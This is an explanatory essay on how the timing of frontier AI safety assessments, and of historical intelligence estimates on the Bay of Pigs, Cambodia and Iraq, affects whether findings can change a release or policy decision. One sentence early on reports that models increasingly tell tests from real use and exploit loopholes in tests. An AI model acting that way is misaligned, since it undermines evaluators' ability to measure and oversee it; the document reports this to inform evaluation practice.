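# Timing of safety assessments relative to frontier AI release decisions

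## What it means for a safety assessment to come too late

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing a new model to the public, these companies normally carry out a safety assessment, a judgement of what harm the model could do, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The judgement rests largely on tests, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, also lists outside research, consultation with experts and experience with models already on the market as inputs. Someone with authority should read the assessment before deciding whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

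A safety assessment can come too late to influence the release decision. By the time the findings arrive, the company may have announced a date or promised the model to customers, which makes a bad result harder to act on. Governments had the same problem long before AI, when leaders asked intelligence agencies about an operation or a war they had already more or less decided on. Those older cases are useful partly because declassified files and official inquiries have since shown who knew what, and when, while most of the equivalent documents at AI companies are still private.

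### How a model gets from training to release

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its weights, over weeks or months. Along the way, the developer saves copies called checkpoints. Testers work on a checkpoint, which may differ from the version the public gets.

OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff or systems before, or without, public release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. A model can therefore be tested before release but after long internal use. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before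 public deployment* (2025) that such a test comes too late to prevent employees from misusing the model, or the model from misbehaving, during that internal use. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum. It also pointed out that a company can withdraw a model from public access, but the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist.

The developer's own teams do some of the testing. External evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, do more of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work and thinks it most valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of ability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as one in which outsiders query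 a checkpoint remotely and never see the systems around it. Until recently they often did this on the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, as Apollo noted in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Safety assessments have begun to start earlier, in some cases by months. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic probing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would host Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months there, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and look at models during training, evaluation and internal deployment. OpenAI had already argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety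 documentation before continuing a major training run. An earlier start does not guarantee that the company will wait for the findings.

The evaluation window is the time between an evaluator's first usable access to a model and the date findings are due. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found windows ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators run public benchmarks and ready-made prompts, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model show what it can do with tools, or repeat a test that broke. A longer window reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. But it also ties up the developer's staff and may delay the launch,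 and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators' version is no longer the relevant one.

Evaluators probably learn less from a week of testing than they used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's safety framework, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some developers treat thresholds as tripwires for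 stopping a release, while others attach required protections to each level. A system card is the developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards.

### What an intelligence estimate is

The most formal intelligence assessment in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* explains that senior policymakers or congressional leaders typically request one, though the National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, can also start one itself. The council first circulates terms of reference, which set the key questions, drafting duties and schedule. Analysts then write a draft, which senior officials from all the agencies review before the agency heads consider it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* says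 the senior officials' review "can be quite lengthy".

According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the National Intelligence Council's stated aim is to give policymakers unbiased information, whether or not its judgements conform to US policy. But there may be no estimate if nobody requests one. The schedule is also set before drafting begins, so a requester in a hurry can limit the time for the work. This happened with the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which the agencies produced in about three weeks.

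### Five moments

"Before" and "after" are slippery words here, because an assessment and a release each stretch over several events. Five of them matter:

1. Commitment: any step that makes it costly to cancel or delay, such as an announced date, a promise to customers or a public political statement.
2. Start of the assessment: evaluators get usable access to the model, or analysts get the question.
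3. Findings: the results reach the people who decide.
4. Release decision: the formal approval to make the model available outside the company. In the intelligence cases, the order to go ahead takes its place.
5. Publication of findings: outsiders can read the results, usually in a system card.

In ordinary risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer analyzes a product's risk and compares it with criteria set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer reduces it and assesses it again, releasing the product only once the risk is acceptable. This sequence does not include a step at which the developer commits to release, and in practice that commitment can come at any point.

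In a hypothetical case, a company announces on 1 March that its new model will be available on 1 April. External evaluators get access on 20 March and report on 27 March. Executives approve the release on 30 March, and the system card comes out with the model on 1 April. The company can truthfully advertise that every test preceded the release, but every test also came after it had committed to a release date. If the evaluators found something on 27 March, the executives had five days to delay or cancel a release that others had already planned around.

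An outsider would struggle to work out how long before a release executives had the safety findings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that under OpenAI's revised safety framework, reports on capabilities and safeguards inform the decision to deploy and come out alongside each launch. A report would therefore carry the same publication date whether executives had its findings for three months or for an afternoon.

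Commitment also comes in degrees. A chief executive's hint is easy to take back, but a signed contract is harder to get out of. A company can also become committed gradually, over several weeks, without anyone deciding to commit.

### Three kinds of failure

People call an assessment "too late" when quite different things have gone wrong, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes no assessment reaches the decision-maker, either because nobody asked for one or because analysts wrote one and nobody passed it on. A rule requiring an assessment before approval would help if it also specified who must read it.

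In other cases, assessors are brought in before release but given too little time. In 2024, OpenAI's testers had about a week before GPT-4o's fixed launch date. A rushed assessment still produces a report, and "we found no serious problem" reads the same after five days of testing as after fifty, unless the report lists what the assessors did not have time to try.

A ratifying assessment is one requested to support a decision already made. More time doesn't fix it, because the choice of questions or assessors has already biased the result. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer selected and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and sometimes could veto publication of negative results. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and argues that developers' own evaluations aim to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they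 should aim to uncover as many failures as possible. This argument rests on incentives, which make ratification likely in general but don't prove that any particular assessment was a formality. A paid assessor can still report bad results. A record of what the company had planned to do if the results were bad would be better evidence, and it is reasonable to be suspicious if there was no such plan.

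The failures can also combine. A leader who wants support for a policy has little reason to allow much time for it.

### What a test is worth once cancelling has a price

A small calculation shows how time and commitment interact. All the numbers in it are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

In a simple example, a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The developer gains 8 by releasing it, but also loses 100 if it is flawed. Releasing it untested is therefore worth 8 − 0.05 × 100 = 3 on average. Cancelling is worth 0 for now, so without a test the developer releases the model.

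Of the two available tests, the long one catches 80% of flaws and the short one catches 30%. Both falsely flag 10% of sound models.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The long test raises an alarm on 40 flawed models and 95 sound ones, 135 in all. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is therefore 40/135, or about 30%, and releasing the model is worth 8 − 29.6 = −21.6, so the developer should cancel. The developer releases the other 865 models, including 10 with a flaw that the test missed, for a total value of 865 × 8 − 10 × 100 = 5,920. Averaged over all 1,000 models, that is 5.92 per model, against 3 without a test, so the long test adds about 2.9.

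The short test raises an alarm on 15 flawed models and the same 95 sound ones. A model that triggers an alarm has only a 14% chance of being flawed (15/110), but cancelling is still better, because releasing it is worth 8 − 13.6 = −5.6. The test misses the other 35 flawed models, so the total is 890 × 8 − 35 × 100 = 3,620, and the test adds only about 0.6 per model.

Suppose the developer has announced a date, so that cancelling has a payoff of −10. With the long test, cancelling is still the better response to an alarm, because releasing has a payoff of −21.6. The 135 cancellations lose 1,350 in total, which leaves 4.57 per model, and the test adds about 1.6. With the short test, releasing after an alarm has a payoff of −5.6, which is better than cancelling. The developer therefore releases whether or not there is an alarm, and the test adds nothing.

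If cancelling costs 40, the developer releases after an alarm from the long test as well.

| Cost of cancelling | Long test adds | Short test adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds are 5.6 for the short test and 21.6 for the long one. Above its threshold, a test makes no difference to the developer's choice between releasing and cancelling.

In this example, the developer ignores a 30% chance of disaster without anyone being dishonest or miscalculating. Given what it has already promised, releasing is the right choice by its own calculation, but that calculation may leave out harm to the public. If half of the 100 in damage falls on the public, the developer sees a loss of only 6.8 from releasing after a long-test alarm, so a cancellation cost of 10 is enough to make it go ahead. It should have cancelled if all the damage is counted.

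A late assessment can regain some influence if its evidence is better. If the long test raised false alarms on 4% of sound models instead of 10%, an alarm would mean a 51% chance of a flaw, and cancelling would be narrowly worthwhile even at a cost of 40. So the later an assessment comes, the more convincing it has to be to affect the decision, but late assessments tend to be hurried.

The example is also too simple, because real developers can do more than release or cancel. They can repair the model, add filters or limit who gets access. Suppose repairs reliably remove any flaw, but the delay lowers the value of a release by 15 in all. After an alarm from the long test, repairing and then releasing is worth 8 − 15 = −7. That is far better than releasing without repairs, at −21.6, even where cancellation means a loss of 40. After an alarm from the short test, repairs are still not worthwhile,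 because releasing without them is worth −5.6. An assessment that comes too late to stop a release may therefore still improve it, if the evidence is good enough to justify the delay.

Judging whether a real assessment came too late means asking what the assessors could have found in the time they had, and what the people in charge would have lost by acting on it. The length of the assessment window, the kind of access and the checkpoint tested help answer the first question, while announcements, contracts and public promises bear on the second. How the release turned out is a poor guide to either, since 950 of the 1,000 imaginary models would have been fine without any test.

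## Cuba 1961 and Cambodia 1970: operations decided without the analysts

Kennedy in 1961 and Nixon in 1970 each approved a military operation that the government's forecasters had not assessed. Nobody asked the forecasters whether Kennedy's landing in Cuba would work. They had written a relevant paper before Nixon's move into Cambodia, but the head of the CIA withheld it.

At the time, the Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior officials, academics and intelligence officers, produced national estimates with its drafting staff, the Office of National Estimates. Both worked for the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA.

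### Who judged the Cuban plan

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to train Cuban exiles abroad and slip them into Cuba to lead guerrilla groups against Fidel Castro's government. By November the agency was preparing most of them for a landing from the sea instead, and by April 1961 it had a brigade of nearly 1,400. General Maxwell Taylor's Cuba Study Group, which investigated the operation afterwards, told President Kennedy that after March 1960 the government had held no formal review of whether it needed a paramilitary operation at all (*Memorandum for the Record*, 1961).

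The CIA's covert side, under Richard Bissell, ran the project and kept the agency's analytical directorate and the Board out of it. Kirkpatrick (1961), the CIA's internal inspector, found in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* that four officers in the project's own paramilitary section interpreted the reports coming out of Cuba. They worked under the Marine colonel who was preparing the landing. The project's leaders concluded that a landing would set off an uprising. Kirkpatrick did not expect people who were working day and night on an invasion to be objective about it. He thought a senior specialist with no stake in the project should have done the analysis.

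Allen Dulles, the CIA director, got his military advice from officers attached to the project. The agency's Project Review Committee never examined the project. The chief of operations for the clandestine service received at least two warnings of dangerous mismanagement but did not get involved.

The estimators did get a question about how other countries would probably react to certain American actions against Castro. The State Department's *February 1961*, a list of documents from that month, includes a memorandum to Dulles on the subject from Abbot Smith, who later chaired the Board. An analyst could answer that question without considering whether 1,400 men could hold a beach or whether anyone would join them.

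### What the Joint Chiefs meant by "fair"

On 28 January 1961 Kennedy told the Defense Department to review the CIA's proposals. That afternoon his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The review went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. They had not designed the plan, but they had very little time to study it. Their staff got its information about the exiles from one briefing on 31 January. On 3 February a general briefed the Chiefs for 20 minutes, and they approved their evaluation the same day.

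The exiles were to land at Trinidad, a town on the south coast near the Escambray mountains. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan* concludes in its summary that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The Chiefs put no number on "fair", but explained what it depended on. The landing force had no amphibious training, and its supply arrangements would fail against "moderate, determined resistance". The Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a large uprising or the landing force was reinforced.

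In the annex, "fair chance" refers specifically to the goal of holding the beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and inspire revolts across Cuba. The Chiefs wrote that they could not assure this, because it depended more on popular support and political work than on military factors, and they listed the degree of popular support as unknown. They were therefore guessing about a largely political question when they called the chance "fair". In context, the word reads more like "possible" than "likely", but an official who read only the summary could easily have missed that.

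The Chiefs also asked that local support be evaluated continuously until the decision to go ahead. This was work for the Board, but the project's own officers kept doing it.

Four days later, officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense departments met to discuss the plan and the Chiefs' evaluation. They raised several questions, including how likely an uprising was, but according to a memo quoted in the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, the plan's soundness was "at no time questioned".

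In late February three officers from the Joint Staff inspected the exiles' base in Guatemala. The Cuba Study Group's *Narrative of the Anti-Castro Cuban Operation Zapata* (1961) reports that the officers put the odds against surprise at about 85 to 15, because the preparations were so visible. According to the accompanying air evaluation, the attack would fail without surprise. Together, these judgements imply at most a 15% chance of success. Yet when the Chiefs approved the inspection report on 10 March, they told McNamara that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

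### Six days in March 1961

On 11 March Bissell recommended the Trinidad landing to Kennedy and the National Security Council. Kennedy was willing to go ahead, but not with anything so "spectacular". He wanted a quiet landing, preferably at night. The State Department wanted an airfield inside the beachhead, so that the United States could say the exiles' air operations came from there.

The CIA's paramilitary staff worked on new plans from 13 to 15 March. Late on the morning of the 14th they presented three outlines to a working group of the Joint Chiefs. On the 15th, after hearing from their own staff, the Chiefs ranked a landing at Zapata, near the Bay of Pigs, as the best of the three. They added that none was as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan. Kennedy heard the options the same day and asked for changes. On the 16th Bissell returned with a revised Zapata plan, and Kennedy told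 the CIA to proceed but still withheld formal approval.

The Chiefs had therefore spent about a day on three outlines. They preferred Trinidad, but Taylor's group concluded that some senior civilians, including McNamara, seemed to have overlooked that preference. A president also can't learn from a ranking of three plans whether the best one is good enough.

Moving the landing from Trinidad to Zapata removed the exiles' escape route. A brigade beaten at Trinidad might have retreated into the mountains and fought on, but Zapata was swamp, which Kirkpatrick called poor guerrilla terrain. The CIA had also stopped training the men as guerrillas the previous November. Yet in April the officials who approved the landing still believed that the brigade could "turn guerrilla" if it lost the beach.

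The Chiefs discussed the plan as a body four more times. They never reviewed the final version, which reached them on 15 April, two days before the landing. They later said they had regarded the operation as the CIA's and had heard the final plan only orally. Because they did not object, others assumed they approved.

Kennedy kept the right to cancel until 24 hours before the landing, but cancelling was becoming harder. Guatemala wanted the exiles gone, and disbanding them would have looked like abandoning the effort against Castro. Bissell had warned in February that the exiles would be "angry, disillusioned and aggressive" if disbanded, according to the A-Mark Foundation. Kennedy gave formal approval around midday on 16 April. The exiles' bombers had already attacked Cuban airfields the day before, and the ships were on their way. The brigade surrendered on 19 April.

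### Would an estimate have stopped the landing?

There is decent evidence that the Board would have told Kennedy to expect no uprising, though it is less clear that he would then have called off the landing. Kirkpatrick found that the latest studies by the Office of National Estimates and others gave "clear warning that a calm reappraisal was necessary". On 11 March the project's planners had counted about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other active opponents in Cuba. By 12 April their figure was nearly 7,000 "insurgents". An outside analyst would surely have questioned this increase of about 4,800 people, because intelligence reports from the same period described Castro's security forces arresting agents and breaking up guerrilla groups.

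But those warnings were already available, and nobody acted on them. Kirkpatrick blamed haste, exhaustion, and preparations that had run far ahead of policy, conditions that would have been the same for one more paper.

A gloomy estimate of Castro's growing strength might even have encouraged the planners to hurry. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* notes that General Lyman Lemnitzer, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that time was working against the United States. Senior officials saw the landing as perhaps the last chance to remove Castro before Soviet-bloc weapons and internal repression made the job too hard for the exiles.

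Kennedy responded to objections by changing the plan. He moved the landing to Zapata and limited the air strikes partly because the State Department worried about the operation's visibility. On the evening of 16 April, the White House cancelled the strikes planned for dawn the next day. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director protested to the Secretary of State, who offered to let them telephone Kennedy, but they declined.

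Some of the planners' defenders argue that this cancellation doomed the landing, so the prediction of an uprising went untested. The Cuba Study Group's *Immediate Causes of Failure of the Operation Zapata* (1961) names a shortage of ammunition as the proximate cause of defeat, and one of Castro's aircraft had sunk a freighter carrying ten days' supply. Kirkpatrick was unconvinced. After the first air strikes, Castro had arrested tens of thousands of suspected opponents, which left few people free to rise up.

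These inquiries also have weaknesses. Taylor's group of four included Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Joint Chiefs, so two members were examining their own conduct. *The Taylor Committee Investigation of the Bay of Pigs* (Pfeiffer, 1984), a critique by a CIA historian, has an appendix headed "Protecting the Kennedy Image". Kirkpatrick wrote with hindsight. The Board's successor estimate has a weakness too, because Castro's victory had strengthened him by the time it appeared in November 1961. That estimate, *The Situation and Prospects in Cuba* (CIA, 1961), credited him with enough popular support and repressive power to cope with threats at home.

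An estimate would probably have had its best chance of influencing Kennedy on 11 March. He was rejecting a plan that day anyway, and he withheld formal approval twice more in the next five days. By 12 April he would have needed much stronger evidence to send the brigade home.

### The paper Richard Helms held back

In April 1970, after Prince Norodom Sihanouk had lost power in Cambodia, the Nixon administration decided to send troops into the country to destroy North Vietnamese bases. Unlike in 1961, the analysts did put their views in writing. The U.S. Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, reconstructed what happened in Book I of its final report (1976).

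Richard Helms, the CIA director, had encouraged the Office of National Estimates to prepare a paper on Indochina for the White House. On 7 April he wrote on an early draft that he wanted a good paper even if he had to make the controversial judgements himself, adding, "We owe it to the policymakers I feel." The draft dated 17 April, *Stocktaking in Indochina: Longer Term Prospects*, was a memorandum, less formal than an NIE. It reached Helms 13 days before the planned incursion.

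The day before the Cambodian incursion began, Helms decided not to send the paper. His handwritten note to the Board's chairman suggested looking at it again on 1 June. A cable to Helms from CIA headquarters, signed Warner (1976), dates the note 29 April.

The analysts had judged that losing the Cambodian bases would endanger Hanoi's strategy in South Vietnam. They thought Cambodia could not deny Hanoi the bases on its own, because that would take heavy, sustained bombing and large numbers of foot soldiers, which only the United States and South Vietnam could supply. This could "seriously handicap" the communists and make the war harder for them to fight, but it "probably would not prevent them from continuing the struggle in some form".

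The Committee summarised the memorandum as arguing that the operation would not thwart North Vietnam's attempt to control Indochina. That summary makes the memorandum sound more negative about an incursion than the passage is. Nixon could have accepted all of it and still gone ahead if he only wanted to set the communists back for a while. The more awkward part for him was how much effort the analysts thought it would take to keep the bases closed.

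### Helms's reasons

When the Committee asked Helms in 1976, he replied that his memory was hazy and referred it to George Carver, his former assistant for Vietnamese affairs. Carver testified that Helms had learned of the incursion in advance on condition that he tell no other analysts, including the Board's chairman. The analysts had therefore written their paper on the assumption that nothing fundamental was about to change. Carver thought Helms had found it unhelpful, even "a little fatuous", to send the paper to people in the White House who knew better and could have dismissed it at once.

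James Graham, a member of the Board, remembered a less technical reason. He said Helms would have judged it "most counterproductive" to send the White House such a negative assessment. A draft of the Committee's text, in the badly scanned cable of 1976, seems to link this to the decision on Cambodia having already been made. Helms himself offered only a general defence. He wrote that a director who swamps a president with paper can lose his audience, and that nobody can force a president to listen to a source he has lost confidence in.

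That fear was reasonable. According to *Good Questions Wrong Answers* (2009), documents from a Cambodian officer contradicted the CIA's estimates of arms moving through the port of Sihanoukville. Henry Kissinger, the National Security Adviser, told Nixon that this was a "failure of the intelligence community" and that he was discussing personnel changes with Helms.

Carver's explanation is still hard to accept in full. He told the Committee that he was relying on a series of conversations and could not cite a particular one. The paper also briefly addressed American intervention, so it remained relevant even though the analysts did not know about the plan. Helms could have added a covering note explaining what the analysts did not know. The White House already knew about the operation, so the note would not have revealed it.

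About six weeks later, with the incursion still under way, the State Department asked for a special estimate of North Vietnamese intentions. By then the operation was public, and the analysts knew about it. Their draft, finished just as the incursion was ending, found that the communists' position was "by no means critical" despite their losses, and urged caution about any lasting effect. Helms withheld this estimate too. Secrecy cannot explain his second decision, which further weakens it as an explanation for the first and makes Graham's explanation more believable.

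The Senate committee could not establish exactly why Helms had acted. It did point out that Carver's account was circular, since by obeying the president's restriction Helms had denied his analysts the information he thought they needed to be useful. It also noted that he had not consulted the Board as a group. John Huizenga, a former chairman of the Board, called both the Cambodian case and the political pressure on a 1969 estimate of Soviet missiles gross interference. In his experience, though, analysts who sensed hostility avoided difficult subjects more often than they changed their conclusions.

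### Would Nixon have changed his mind?

Sending the paper to the White House on 29 April probably would not have made a difference. Troops were about to move, and officials could easily have set aside a mixed paper by analysts who did not know the plan. The defence that the paper came too late is much weaker for 17 April, when Helms first had the draft. It still needed work, but if he had sent it quickly, it might have reached the White House while officials were considering what to do.

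Even then, Nixon had other intelligence, including a February NIE and a steady flow of current reports. CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 15 April 1970* (1970) included an annex on how the war probably looked from Hanoi. Kissinger's staff also obtained a paper directly from the Office of National Estimates before Helms had cleared it. Holdridge summarised the paper in *ONE Estimate of Hanoi's Strategy in Cambodia*, writing that Hanoi would have to reassess its ability to continue the war along present lines if it lost the use of Cambodia. A president who favoured an incursion would have found that encouraging.

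By 21 April the CIA, at Nixon's request, was passing Hanoi a threat that American forces would strike the bases if communist troops attacked Phnom Penh, according to the CIA's *Conveying the Word to Hanoi* (1970). Had the memorandum not been withheld, it would have had to influence a policy that was already taking shape.

Nixon showed more interest in analysis after the operation. On 6 June he ordered an urgent study of American policy in Indochina, with particular attention to Cambodia, as the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy Objectives in Indo-China* (1970) shows. In September he had follow-up questions about a special estimate on Cambodia's prospects, according to the National Security Council's *CIA's Memorandum and SNIE on Cambodia* (1970). So Helms was wrong if he thought that Nixon would never engage with an estimate on Cambodia, though it is much easier to ask questions after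 an operation than to welcome doubts beforehand.

### Keeping the plan secret from the analysts

Secrecy kept the Cuban plan from people who could have criticised it, but not from the press. American newspapers reported on the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months before the landing. On 5 April 1961 the head of the US Information Agency, Edward R. Murrow, heard about the coming landing from a *New York Times* reporter. Within the project, security rules barred the chief of the regular intelligence section from the war room. Officials handed out papers at the start of meetings and collected them at the end, so even those who knew about the plan had little chance to study it.

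A president can get an estimate without revealing a plan by asking about a hypothetical one. The Office of National Estimates had already written such an estimate for Cambodia in February 1969. CIA's *Reactions to a US Course of Action* (1969) assessed, under stated assumptions, the likely reactions to American air or ground attacks on communist bases there. Helms could have asked for an update in April 1970, perhaps as one of several contingencies. The analysts would not have known the size or length of the real operation, and some might have guessed why he was asking, but he would at least have had a paper on the question Nixon was deciding.

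## Iraq 2002: the American estimate written in three weeks

Before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, and the intelligence agencies produced one in under three weeks. Its most important judgements, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, were wrong. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical one and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

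The short deadline caused some of the mistakes in the estimate, but the worst ones were already in the papers from which the agencies assembled it.

### From the first speech to the votes

United Nations inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and American agencies learned little about its weapons afterwards. The agencies' last full joint assessment was from December 2000. They had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

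The administration made its public case before the estimate was written. On 26 August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney told veterans in Nashville that there was no doubt Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush made the case to the UN General Assembly on 12 September.

Members of the Senate's intelligence committee requested the estimate. Richard Durbin wrote to George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, on 9 September, and the committee's chairman, Bob Graham, wrote the next day. Tenet had ordered work to begin by the morning of 12 September. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin also sent letters over the following five days.

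Priest (2004) reported in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* that Tenet had resisted producing the estimate. On 17 September Senator Richard Lugar pointed out that the president did not have an NIE on Iraq either. Tenet replied that the agencies had covered Iraq in several estimates on missiles, and that he saw the president six mornings a week.

The first draft went out on 23 September. Analysts from the agencies met to discuss it on the 25th and received a second draft on the 26th. The agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October. It reached Congress that evening, a day before a closed Senate hearing, according to *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*, a June 2003 NNBW news report.

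On 4 October the CIA released an unclassified white paper of 28 pages, less than a third the length of the classified estimate. Three days later, in Cincinnati, Bush warned that the final proof "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Senator Ron Wyden criticised the phrase in *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*. The House authorised war by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate by 77 to 23 on 11 October.

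### The steps that the agencies shortened

The agency heads typically approve an NIE on the day they receive it, so any serious criticism has to come earlier. Specialists from each agency argue over the draft at one or more coordination meetings, and an agency that loses an argument can add a dissent. The draft then usually goes to other intelligence officials for peer review and to a panel of outside experts.

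The National Intelligence Council's 1994 guidelines allowed a "fast track" of two to three weeks, compared with four to eight weeks for a normal estimate. But the council's vice chairman told the Senate committee that estimates typically took three to six months and that even 60 days would be very fast. During the Suez crisis of 1956, officials drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour and cleared it within a few hours, but they had only one narrow question to answer. In 2002 the agencies had to cover Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological programmes as well as its missiles and drones.

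The officers in charge saved time by copying text from the agencies' existing papers. Specialists had two days with the first draft before the coordination meeting. The council skipped both the peer review and the outside panel. Its vice chairman said that having four senior officers work on the estimate amounted to a "virtual peer review", and that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus". This defence is hard to accept because two agencies inside the government disagreed with the CIA about the most important piece of nuclear evidence.

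It isn't clear who chose 1 October. The vice chairman said the CIA's congressional office had agreed the date with the Senate committee, but neither had any record of it.

The rush affected how the estimate recorded dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but its dissent appeared in the section on aluminium tubes. One of the bureau's analysts also doubted that Iraq intended its drones for biological attacks, but he did not join the Air Force's dissent on that point. When the committee asked him why, he blamed "the speed of the process".

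The agencies made a more serious slip in the key judgements, the summary at the front, where they wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst later said the sentence should have begun with "we assess", as similar statements did in the main text. A State Department analyst noted that many readers never get past the key judgements.

### Sixty thousand aluminium tubes

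The agencies based much of their judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme on metal tubes. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast inside a thin-walled tube, called a rotor, to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 900 millimetres long and 81 across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick.

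On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed the next day. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. Iraq was also haggling over prices with several suppliers, which looked more like ordinary military purchasing than a secret bomb programme.

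A month later the Energy analysts found a better explanation. Iraq had long used similar tubes to make 81-millimetre rockets, and had declared more than 66,000 of them to inspectors in 1996. In August 2001 the department published an eight-page analysis noting that the old and new tubes had the same dimensions and alloy.

The CIA held to its view of the tubes. In July 2001 it had reported that their dimensions "match" those of the Zippe centrifuge, a 1950s design, but their walls were more than three times as thick as in any of Zippe's designs, and the tubes were more than twice as long. Over the following year the agency issued at least nine more reports on the tubes without adding new support for its view. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not check them.

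The CIA grew more confident because experts on conventional weapons at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. An analyst at the center did not know the Medusa's specifications and had not read the Energy Department's papers.

*Case Study: Iraq* (2005), part of the report of the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, says that a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications in early September 2002. The agency refused, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. On 16 September the CIA gave contractors a stack of its own data and analysis. The contractors did not consult the Energy Department, and reported the next day that the tubes suited centrifuges. Tenet told senators that he first learned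 of the disagreement in the middle of that month, almost a year and a half after it began.

The estimate's main text on the tubes came from a CIA paper. At the meeting on 25 September, the Defense Intelligence Agency sided with the CIA and the State Department sided with Energy, so the agencies that analyse every kind of evidence were split two against two. Two agencies that mainly collect intercepted communications and satellite images also supported the CIA. The key judgements could therefore state that "most agencies" saw the tube purchases as part of "compelling evidence" of a revived programme.

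The classified estimate included the dissents. The Energy Department's appeared in brackets in the key judgements, and both dissenting agencies argued their case at length later in the document. A careful reader could have found the dissents, but would also have had to know that the Energy Department's opinion on centrifuges deserved more weight than a count of agencies suggested.

Some of the Energy Department's objections needed little technical knowledge to follow. According to the WMD Commission, the department argued that the tubes would have made such inefficient centrifuges that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce material for one bomb a year. The order was large enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run. The estimate also cites a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that the purchase was important. But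 an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 per tube for tubes made to looser specifications.

The overall conclusion might not have changed even if the Energy Department had won the argument about the tubes. The department still believed, based on other purchases and activities, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and only the State Department dissented. But CIA analysts told the Senate committee that the tubes were the main part of their case. Without the tubes, the agencies would have had much less reason to call the evidence compelling.

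### A public paper begun in May

Work on the white paper of 4 October began before work on the estimate, although the paper looks like a summary of it. On 8 May 2002 the office of the CIA's deputy director asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, which a committee of senior officials at the National Security Council had requested. An analyst finished an early draft by 22 May, four months before the first draft of the estimate.

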